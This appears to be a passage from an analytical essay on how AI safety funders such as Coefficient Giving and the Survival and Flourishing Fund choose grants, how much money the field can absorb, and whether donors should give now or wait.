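These reasons also answer much of Alexander's question about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A quick grant can do good if it reaches an organisation that a larger funder likes but has not had time to review. Muehlhauser said that many of the fund's grantees were groups Coefficient was happy to support generously. For some others, he had private information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have decided differently. That is a weakness of quick grants, but nobody outside Coefficient can tell how often it matters. He also expected most of his team's new staff time to go into finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill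 them, which takes much longer than answering applications.

Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups on Alexander's list, most of them within the previous year. The question behind their supposed shortage of money was therefore how much more they should get.

### What a refusal tells an outsider

An organisation without a grant may never have been appraised, so lacking a grant is weaker evidence against it than being declined after an investigation. Suppose that half of the organisations in a field are good and half are weak. A funder has time to investigate 60 percent of each group, and funds 90 percent of the good ones it investigates and 20 percent of the weak ones. If an outsider knows only that an organisation has no grant, the chance that it is good falls from 50 to 34 percent. If the outsider knows that the funder investigated and declined,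 the chance falls to 11 percent.

Even when a funder refuses after a careful investigation, the refusal can rest on evidence that other donors already have. In 2011 and 2012 Karnofsky gave great weight to the institute's lack of expert endorsements. A donor who already thought less of the institute for that reason, and then lowered their opinion again because GiveWell had turned it down, would have counted the same evidence twice. The objections to the institute's management were more useful, because most donors had not studied its management so closely.

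Several decisions by different funders may also reflect the views of the same few people. Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna all commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post. In 2016 Amodei advised on the grant to MIRI and Beckstead led the investigation. Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, paid more than $6 million of the 2020 grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). The later decisions reversed the earlier one, so these people were willing to change their minds, but an outsider who wants a second opinion should seek it from someone outside this group.

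A refusal is most useful when the funder publishes its reasons, as Karnofsky did. Someone who thought in 2012 that he was wrong about tools and agents could still take the theft and the missing goals seriously. Funders don't publicly explain most refusals. One reader of the 2026 exchange proposed that Coefficient at least tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. Until funders share such information, a donor can ask the organisation whether the larger funder has investigated it, and if so, when and how much money the organisation was asking for at the time.

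## How do funders choose among organisations today?

At Coefficient Giving, one staff member investigates a possible grant and usually one other person approves it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead asks a dozen evaluators what each applicant could do with more money, then uses a computer program to turn their answers into grants.

### One investigator and one approver

Most Coefficient grants begin when a grantmaker finds a promising person or organisation, not when somebody applies. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the work into five stages:

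1. **Strong interest.** The grantmaker talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time. Staff often skip this stage for renewals of a similar size.
2. **Investigation.** The grantmaker asks what the organisation would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the organisation's time.
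3. **Conditional approval.** The grantmaker writes up the case, and the approvers often decide within one or two weeks.
4. **Formal approval.** Coefficient recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants go through. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 for foreign universities.
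5. **Follow-up.** The grantmaker usually asks for news about every six months. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports, but a renewal requires a new investigation.

Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 that it had sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and staff have shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. Staff approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

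Coefficient has too few grantmakers, and shorter investigations let each of them handle more grants. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour, so an extra week on one doubtful grant delays about $670,000 in other grants. The extra week may still be worthwhile if it could prevent a $10 million mistake, but probably not if the grant is for $200,000.

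With only one approver, fewer people can catch an investigator's error. Errors at Coefficient Giving matter most because it supplies over half of the field's money. Outsiders are also less able to catch them than they used to be. Coefficient no longer writes in detail about every grant, though it is more likely to do so for large ones, according to its *Our Grantmaking So Far*.

### Coefficient's funding bar

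Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* covers cost-effectiveness among several other topics, including the organisation's leaders, its place in the field, the size of the grant, and the investigator's reservations.

Coefficient Giving has explained its calculations mainly for global health. It measures benefits in a unit equal to the value of one dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. It counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units, so its bar of one such year for every $50 is about 2,000 units per dollar.

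Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* works through a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff guessed that the drug might prevent a tenth of deaths among treated patients, and that 3.3 million patients a year would take it. That would save about 540,000 years of healthy life annually. They assumed that the grant would bring the drug into use one year sooner, that all the research and rollout would cost $7 million, and that the trials had a 40 percent chance of success:

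540,000 × 100,000 × 0.4 / $7 million ≈ 3,000 units per dollar

The grant met the funder's threshold. More than a year later, staff thought that the chance of success should have been about 30 percent, but that the grant would speed up the tuberculosis drug's adoption by closer to three years than one. They also expected adoption to take ten years longer than first assumed, by which time fewer people would have the disease. Together these changes nearly double the estimate. If an estimate for a well-understood disease can change this much, one for AI safety is unlikely to be more precise.

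Staff consider these figures alongside the organisation's record and any benefits they cannot quantify. Some of the inputs to the figures are judgements. In the estimate for the lead-paint scanner, for example, staff gave the development of the method 10 percent of the credit for its benefits, and the rest to the regulators and campaigners who would put it to use.

None of the four published sample calculations concerns existential risk. The bar for funding that work has been set by comparison with earlier grants. After FTX collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist work and ranked nearly all such grants from the previous 18 months. It compared two grants by asking which it would make if it could make only one. Staff sometimes split a grant, because the first million dollars to a project could rank far above the next million.

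They sorted the ranked grants into tiers and estimated how much they could spend each year without exhausting their capital too soon. They then decided to fund everything at least as good as the fourth tier, and some of the fifth. About 55 percent of the earlier grants, by value, would have met the new standard.

Open Philanthropy recognised that estimating the value of each dollar would have been better in theory. Its staff had tried this several times without getting results they trusted enough to act on. Ranking is easier because it only requires judging which of two grants is better. But only people who know the earlier grants can apply a bar based on a ranking, and Open Philanthropy did not publish its ranking.

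### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because evaluators and funders can simulate how the grants would change if they changed their opinions.

An applicant first asks for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people who each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Receiving one guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. Manifund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluators considered in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so these people largely decide which applications are considered.

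The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the rest of the process:

1. Each evaluator states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more.
2. The evaluators meet, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their numbers.
3. The funders state in a similar way how much they value letting each evaluator direct another dollar. This determines the evaluators' budgets.
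4. The program lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn it gives a small sum from one evaluator's budget to the applicant for whom that evaluator thinks the next dollar is most valuable.
5. The funders look at the result and can change it.

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, each have $300,000 to divide between the Harbour Institute and Beacon, an invented AI laboratory. The table shows how many points each evaluator gives to each successive $100,000 an organisation receives.

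| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on Harbour | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth on Beacon | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar on Harbour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar on Beacon | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

For simplicity, each turn in this example is worth $100,000, though in an early funding round it was $1,000. Ruth gives her first $100,000 to Harbour, where she values it at 10 points, and Omar gives his to Beacon, where he values it at 9. Ruth then values Harbour's second $100,000 at 7 and Beacon's second at 5, so she chooses Harbour again. Omar chooses Beacon again. On their last turns, Ruth chooses Harbour, by 4 points to 3, and Omar chooses Beacon, so each organisation receives $300,000.

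The funders' trust in the evaluators sometimes changes this result. If Ruth has $500,000 and Omar has $100,000, each organisation still gets $300,000, because Ruth switches to Beacon once Harbour's next dollar becomes less valuable than Beacon's. If the amounts are reversed, Harbour gets only $100,000.

Harbour does well in the first case although Omar thinks little of it. This is deliberate, as the fund says the S-process generally favours proposals that excite at least one evaluator over those that everybody mildly likes. Evaluators who strongly object to a grant can have an asterisk put beside it in the public list. A $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute in 2024 has two asterisks.

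Since 2024 the fund has also given some weight to the evaluators' average opinion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the program creates an artificial evaluator whose numbers are the average of the other evaluators' numbers. If this evaluator controlled all $600,000 in the example, Harbour would get $200,000 and Beacon $400,000.

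Averaging is the only step that requires everyone to use the same scale. If Omar multiplied all his numbers by ten, his own choices would stay the same, but the average evaluator would now give Beacon $500,000 unless the program first corrected for the difference in scale.

The choice of evaluators matters a great deal. In 2024, three groups assessed the same eligible applications and often disagreed. The main track had six evaluators, and two smaller tracks, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness, had three each.

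| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | $71,000 | $352,000 | $0 | $82,000 |
| Global Shield | $39,000 | $353,000 | $0 | $32,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $0 | $0 | $419,000 | $119,000 |

The tracks' aims and budgets explain part of the difference. Even so, a refusal in one round is weak evidence about an organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again with new evaluators, but it gives them no feedback.

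Applicants can also gain by asking for more. In an early round, evaluators entered the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. By default, the program drew a straight line between the two, so the value of each further dollar fell steadily to zero. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 points. If the organisation can use only $200,000, the value falls to 5 points after the first $100,000. If it convinces the evaluator that it could use $1 million, the value after $100,000 is still 9 points, which puts it ahead of similarly rated applicants that asked for less. Evaluators could prevent this by bending the line, but only if they noticed the problem.

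Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has hardly changed since then, apart from an extra preliminary round. Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part four times, thinks the fund is unusually good at shutting out people who try to game it.

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the recorded numbers to show other donors where more money would go. It ran the program again with an extra $5 million, as its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* explains. Coefficient would find this harder to do, because its grantmakers do not state, in a form that a program can reuse, how the value of extra money to each organisation declines as it receives more.

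### The 2026 round

In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its estimated range of $14 million to $28 million. Nearly half, $31.22 million, came from the freedom track, from which the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The rest came from the main track ($13.49 million), the average evaluator ($10.40 million) and the fairness track ($8.02 million).

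The Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that the main track would have the largest budget. But under the S-process, the amount each evaluator directs depends on how much confidence the funders have in that evaluator, so such announcements are not a reliable guide to the tracks' budgets.

The round also had other problems. Ethan Ashkie heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process. In September he admitted that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applicants whom evaluators had recommended got nothing because the company declined to handle their grants.

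The company claims the right to refuse any grant whose risks it thinks outweigh the benefits. For example, it does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. To help judge disputed cases, it invited a panel of organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and answer "positive", "negative" or "abstain". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the panel only gives advice. But the company had first told evaluators that the panel would vote on grants and could veto them, a mistake for which Ashkie took responsibility.

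The panel has nine member organisations, four of which have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. They know the field well, but they may be judging competitors. In 2024 the fund recommended about $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety, $383,000 for FAR AI and $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. The company shares panel members' individual answers only with its staff and the funders. This lets members speak freely, but applicants cannot correct false criticism.

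The fund announced its recommendations on 30 September but withdrew one within days because of the recipient's public statements. By mid-October the round's total had fallen by about $1.4 million. An applicant who filed by the April deadline therefore waited over five months for an answer that could still change.

### Faster and more open routes

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to speed up a process like this one. The plan is to hold a round every month. Funders and evaluators each list what they would support, in order of preference.

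If several of the funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. A funder with $8 million to give and another with $2 million would pay $80,000 and $20,000 towards a $100,000 project. This deals with a weakness of taking turns, which let Ruth pay nothing towards Beacon, though she thought it worth supporting, because Omar funded it.

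Evaluators on the platform receive 2 percent of the money they direct. The fee pays for their time, but it also gives them a reason to recommend spending money when saving it might be better. By 1 November the platform had not published the results of its first round.

A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a donor and has full discretion over how to grant it. Manifund's regrantors can decide within days, and the platform publishes every proposal and grant. Manifund moved about $7 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, runs a $500,000 fund there and aims to decide within a week. A regrantor can act on knowledge that would be hard to prove to a committee, such as experience of working with the applicant. Close ties to applicants can also lead to favouritism, but publishing the grants at least lets others object.

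In an open call, the funder chooses a subject and a deadline, and anyone eligible can apply. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a large example. Open calls can reach researchers whom no grantmaker has met, but reading the applications takes time. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls on AI safety in May 2026 and planned to decide by the summer, but had announced no winners by November. In a smaller call by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million and 33 received money, about one in 18.

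| Procedure | Who decides | Usual time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | An investigator and usually one approver | One to three months of investigation, recently less | Basic facts about most grants, sometimes late |
| S-process | Twelve evaluators and the funders | Six to eight months for a whole round | Sums recommended by each track |
| Lightcone Commons | Fifteen evaluators and the funders | Aims for monthly rounds | No first-round results by November 2026 |
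| Manifund regrantors | One person | Days | Every proposal and grant |

Having more evaluators does not always bring more independent opinions. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, both evaluate for Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists both as evaluators for that year, along with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. In the S-process, evaluators with a conflict of interest over an organisation cannot fund it and must stay out of the discussion except to answer questions. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but evaluators who share a view of AI risk may still favour the same kinds of work.

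### Appraisal by outsiders

Donors who cannot investigate organisations themselves can use other people's appraisals. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more and to do so effectively, assesses the funds and advisers that choose charities, but not the charities themselves. It asks whether relying on a fund is among the most cost-effective ways to give in its area.

Since 2023, Giving What We Can had relied on two funds for global catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, but both are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation.

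Giving What We Can will not apply its verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund to that fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the new fund has different managers and a somewhat different purpose, and that an evaluation requires a record of grants. This is sensible, since the earlier verdict was largely about the old managers' judgement. But it leaves small donors with no evaluated AI-risk fund to follow at the end of 2026, when more money than ever is entering the field. Giving What We Can plans to hold at least part of what it receives until it finishes further evaluations in early 2027.

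In 2021 NunoSempere reviewed nine longtermist organisations, including ALLFED and 80,000 Hours, and set out the questions someone would have to answer to estimate each one's impact. The review included some rough numbers but no final figures for ranking the organisations.

The pseudonymous writer Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities from 2016 to 2021. Larks read much of the research the groups had produced that year and used personal judgement to assess it. Larks also compared their reserves with their spending to calculate how long their money would last. This approach suits organisations that publish papers but can undervalue those that advise governments in private.

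Mowshowitz published long reviews of nonprofits in 2024 and 2025, based largely on what he learned as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He rates each group's need for money and his confidence in the group in words such as "high" and "medium", and does not estimate how much risk the group removes. He covers many more groups than NunoSempere did, but a donor who follows both Mowshowitz and the fund is partly counting the same opinion twice.

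### Where calculation gives way to judgement

No funder in this field seems to choose most of its grants by estimating how many basis points of risk each dollar would remove. The numbers in the S-process are still opinions, though they make it look more mathematical than Coefficient's investigations. Ruth can give Harbour 10 points without explaining how its work would prevent a pandemic. But she does have to say how much more useful she thinks Harbour's first $100,000 would be than its third, which a written recommendation can easily leave vague.

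As another compromise, a manager of the former Long-Term Future Fund calculated the value of whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers, and then mostly used rules of thumb to judge individual applicants. This saves time by limiting calculation to questions that recur often enough to justify the effort.

Coefficient may skip a full cost-effectiveness analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model. The exception for very small grants is reasonable, because the analysis could cost more than it saves. The exception for grants that are hard to model could cover much of existential-risk research, including the largest grants. For a grant like the $160 million to Resolution, several independent estimates might be rough but would cost little relative to the grant, and wide disagreement between them would show which assumptions needed more work. To save grantmakers' time,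 Coefficient could pay outside reviewers, as it did when eight academics helped to assess MIRI's research for a grant of $500,000.

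## How much more money can the research use well?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can use well within a given time. It depends on how many good organisations exist, how many people could work in them, and how many grantmakers can tell good proposals from bad ones. Donors expect to give AI safety about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and nobody knows whether the field's capacity has grown as fast.

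### Why the next dollar usually does less

Funders who choose well pay for the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. Skilled people are also scarce. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual on how to spend billions on AI safety estimates that a few thousand people work on AI risk. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 would pay for 3,700 people, which may be the whole field. Any money beyond that would either bring in newcomers, who need training, or raise the pay of people who would do the work anyway.

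Organisations also need time to hire. One that doubles its staff in a year has to find managers, and its best researchers spend months interviewing and training. Kaufman (2025), who runs a project to detect new pathogens, says in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that the same is true in biosecurity.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns decline gradually over the whole history of a problem. They can decline much more steeply within a single year. The next table shows an invented field in which each extra $100 million achieves half as much as the one before.

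| Spending in one year | Risk it removes | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 10 basis points | $10 million |
| Second $100 million | 5 basis points | $20 million |
| Third $100 million | 2.5 basis points | $40 million |
| Fourth $100 million | 1.25 basis points | $80 million |
| Fifth $100 million | 0.6 basis points | $160 million |

With $400 million, this field removes 18.75 basis points of risk, at an average of about $21 million per basis point. A donor who relied on that average would expect another $100 million to remove 4.7 basis points, but it would remove only 0.6.

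### Why it can sometimes do more

Returns can also rise with scale, especially if the work has large fixed costs. Resolution, the new alignment organisation, gives security as an example. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who cannot keep the models secure, and one large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. If a secure system costs $10 million a year, the cost per researcher is $1 million with ten researchers and $125,000 with eighty.

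A research organisation can spend more on computing power without hiring many new staff. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, and expects most of its impact to come from doing this on a large scale. It also hopes that researchers in different areas will fill gaps in one another's work. For example, they might use game theory to show that a training method has a safe outcome, and learning theory to show whether training would ever reach it.

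*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a more general reason. They assume that as people become better prepared, the chance of advanced AI turning out well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. On the lower part of the curve, each step of preparation helps more than the last, so a funder with little money may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

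Nobody knows whether AI safety is on such a curve. Resolution's founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they are not confident that automated research will work in time.

New organisations can raise the returns on later money. Suppose organisations founded this year let the invented field spend twice as much at each price next year. The first $200 million would then cost $10 million per basis point, and the next $200 million would cost $20 million per basis point. A $400 million budget would remove 30 basis points instead of 18.75. If this year's second $100 million paid for that growth, it would remove an extra 11.25 basis points next year, more than twice what it would remove as ordinary research funding.

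### The large grants of 2026

Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They show how quickly some organisations think they can grow.

| Recipient | Amount | Period or speed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation | A new organisation for alignment research |
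| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years | Expansion of a technical laboratory |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Roughly tripling its capacity |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Approved 12 days after the first conversation | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Coefficient's grant to Epoch is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. Its average yearly support has risen to well over two and a half times the earlier level.

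Resolution was only about a month old when it announced its grant, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base grant and that the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. This is a sensible way to handle doubts about how much money Resolution can use well, because Coefficient does not have to guess how fast it can grow.

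These grants are good evidence that organisations can accept far more money than before, but much weaker evidence that they can use it well, since most of it is still unspent.

Some of the growth also takes researchers away from other groups. Resolution's founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and that people early in their careers may lose opportunities because it does not plan to train them. To estimate what the $160 million adds, a funder would have to subtract the research that Resolution's staff would have done in their old jobs.

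### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it achieves. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and considers more than $100 million possible. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and when nobody has time to investigate a possible grant, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

The lower figure is plausible. The Counterfactual puts the number of AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60, so each would have to handle about $31 million to $62 million to give away $1.85 billion. Coefficient's technical AI safety team made $140 million in grants in 2025 with three investigators. But these sums count the full value of each grant, even if a new grantmaker only made it six months sooner than a colleague would have.

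The best evidence that more grantmakers would help comes from Julian Hazell, who worked on AI grants at Coefficient. The Counterfactual quotes him as saying that his team had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, while the impact per dollar seemed to stay about the same. If so, the team had been turning away or missing projects as good as the ones it funded. But the team was judging its own choices, and it did so before most of the grants could have shown results. Its experience also predates the much larger budgets of 2026.

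A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) doubts that a lack of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important ideas that others underrate. Full-time grantmaking is, in his view, a poor way to develop this ability because it leaves little time for research or building organisations. Hiring more grantmakers would speed up the reading of proposals, but it might not ease the shortage of such people if the new staff all learn the same views from the same colleagues.

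### Larger organisations or new ones

Expanding successful groups is the simplest way to spend more, because funders already know the people. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top researchers. Other funders also help successful groups expand. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others committed money in 2025 to FAR.AI, an established safety research group.

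Some funders think the field mainly lacks organisations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a search for founders, which its *Project Tailwind* presents as an attempt to build the kind of safety institutions that aviation and medicine already have. Coefficient employs talent scouts, pays people who refer successful founders, and holds pitch days for candidates. It particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies, who would bring in experience from outside the nonprofit field. A founder who leaves Redwood mostly moves experience from one nonprofit to another.

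The Transformative AI Fund starts at a much smaller scale. It replaces LTFF, whose managers announced in August 2026 that they would close it. Many other funders had entered AI safety since LTFF began in 2017, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. The grants that most excited one manager, such as unusual ones to individuals, companies or policy projects, also tended to create legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund.

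LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and gave the other $0.9 million to the new fund. They did not pass on the LTFF name, because they thought the fund's reputation under that name rested on the judgement of particular people.

EA Funds, which runs the new fund, argues that more people would start organisations if they could rely on early money, because founders usually face months of uncertain fundraising. The fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, and a pilot project can depend on getting its first $25,000. EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

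Small grants can matter a great deal to later funders, but they cannot absorb a large sum. LTFF made more than 820 grants in nine years, totalling just under $35 million. Resolution's grant is over four times that total. The new fund will also support work on biosecurity and nuclear war only where it overlaps with AI, so it does little for founders who work on other existential risks.

### Spending on something other than research

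The Counterfactual argues that neither approach can absorb billions of dollars soon, and that technical research protects people only if governments require companies to use it. It therefore proposes spending most of the money on media campaigns, lobbying and elections, which can already absorb huge budgets. A major film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion. In 2025 the AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the US government, while one of the main safety lobbying groups spent $310,000.

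The essay makes a good case that a few million dollars more could help safety groups be heard in Washington. Its case for billions is weaker, because an industry's ability to spend money does not show that the spending would reduce risk. One of its own examples is a reason for caution, because a documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. The essay attributes the low sales to poor distribution and points out that *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. That may be right, but it means that success depended on something other than the budget.

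Much of the available money also cannot go to politics. The 2026 essay *We need unhobbled donors* notes that most AI safety money is tax-deductible, which limits how much of it recipients can spend on lobbying, and that an individual can give a political campaign no more than $7,000. So a foundation with a billion dollars to spare can't simply move it from research to elections.

The source of the money also limits its use. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, told Transformer that it accepts no donations from AI companies or their executives. If most new donors come from AI companies, the independent groups that examine those companies may stay short of money while other parts of the field have plenty.

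### Fears of easy money

Some people who remember 2022, when FTX's founder was giving generously, expect that a new surge of money will lower standards. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, Jenn recalls complaints that people were pretending to care about a cause to get grants and trading tips online on how to pass the selection. One programme offered $50,000 scholarships with no conditions, some of them to teenagers. FTX's collapse ended the discussion before anybody had worked out what to do about these problems.

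Those complaints are anecdotes that do not show what share of the money was wasted. But one reader of Jenn's essay explained why the problem should grow with the budget. The extra projects a funder can afford tend to come from less tested applicants and cover less familiar subjects, so they are easier to fake. The reader suggested asking applicants to show something new they had already done on the problem they want to work on. Funders could check this quickly, though the requirement would exclude people who need money before they can start.

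Faster approval increases the danger. When Coefficient approves a $10 million grant 12 days after a first conversation, it relies heavily on what it already knows about the person. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which makes fraud or incompetence unlikely. The same speed would be much riskier with an unknown founder.

### Give now or wait

Donors who expect far more money to arrive soon have a reason to give early. Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If a donor has already given $100,000 this year, another $100,000 would raise the charity's income by 9 percent if given now, or by 1 percent if given next year.

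The invented field gives a similar result. Suppose other donors will provide $100 million this year and $400 million next year. An extra $100 million removes 5 basis points of risk if a donor gives it now and 0.6 if the donor waits until next year. Even if the donor doubled the money by investing it, the $200 million would remove only about 0.9 basis points.

This argument depends on the new money arriving. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimates that donors made rich by AI could want to give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. She estimates that $50 billion would pay for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress.

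In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich doubts that the new donors will spend a tenth of their assets each year, because wealthy people have usually given only 1 to 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, the $370 billion in Ransohoff's model would yield less than $6 billion a year. Coefficient's Alexander Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average, but Reich pointed out that many funds can pay out almost nothing even when the average is high. Berger still advises donors with money available now to spend it faster, since there may be fewer cost-effective funding gaps later.

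Early money can also pay for work that would finish too late if it were funded later. A new institute needs years to earn the trust of officials, and a researcher who starts training in 2028 may be ready too late if AI transforms society before 2030. Coefficient thinks that resources are worth more to organisations today than in two years. Food research also benefits from early money, because a crop trial takes a whole growing season however much funding it has.

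Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model also supports faster spending. Its results suggested that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, when they were spending at most 3 percent. The best rate was about 35 percent if human-level AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and would be hard to make safe. These percentages are very rough, because the inputs were guesses and readers later found errors in the model's mathematics.

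A donor can also start from uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* begins with a donor who would give equal amounts every year until then if the date were known. With two years left, the donor would give half the money this year, and with ten years left, a tenth. If the donor thinks the two dates are equally likely, the simple average is 30 percent. This method leaves out investment returns, which are the main argument for waiting.

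William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, makes that argument in the group's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* He and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that investments will grow 10 to 100 times in value as AI advances. They also consider the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Donors could then pay AI systems to do work that now requires scarce experts.

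Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of a year's philanthropy now. If everybody's investments grew tenfold, the donor would have $10 billion, but other donors might by then be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion would be only 1 percent of it. According to Manifund, MacAskill thought a large donor might give about 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30 to 50 percent. (It also has an interest in early giving, and one of its suggestions is to give $100 million to its own programme.)

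The two sides differ partly over whether a gift's effect depends on its size or on its share of all giving. If later money can buy almost unlimited research from AI systems, the absolute sum matters and waiting looks better. If donors will compete for a limited number of good projects, the share matters more. MacAskill's plan also requires that people can still influence events during the explosion and can trust the AI systems they use. Even MacAskill would give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the best current opportunities, and he thinks the best of all may be spending that prepares donors to give well later, which includes founding organisations now.

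Donors may also wait in order to learn more. One participant in the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* once found this reason persuasive, but had come to think that the answers would arrive only after most of the time for starting new projects had passed.

### The funding bar when money outgrows projects

When a funder's budget grows faster than its supply of good projects, its funding bar falls. In the invented field, a budget of $100 million funds only projects that cost $10 million per basis point, while a budget of $400 million also funds projects that cost $80 million per basis point. Accepting the more expensive projects is not necessarily a mistake. For a donor who counts only people alive today, health charities become the better choice at $4 billion per basis point, which is far above $80 million.

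But a funder should not lower its standards just to spend its balance. Each project it funds should do more good than the same money could do later or for another risk. LTFF's managers applied this principle when they closed the fund, choosing a way to pass on the balance that did not require them to lower their standards much.

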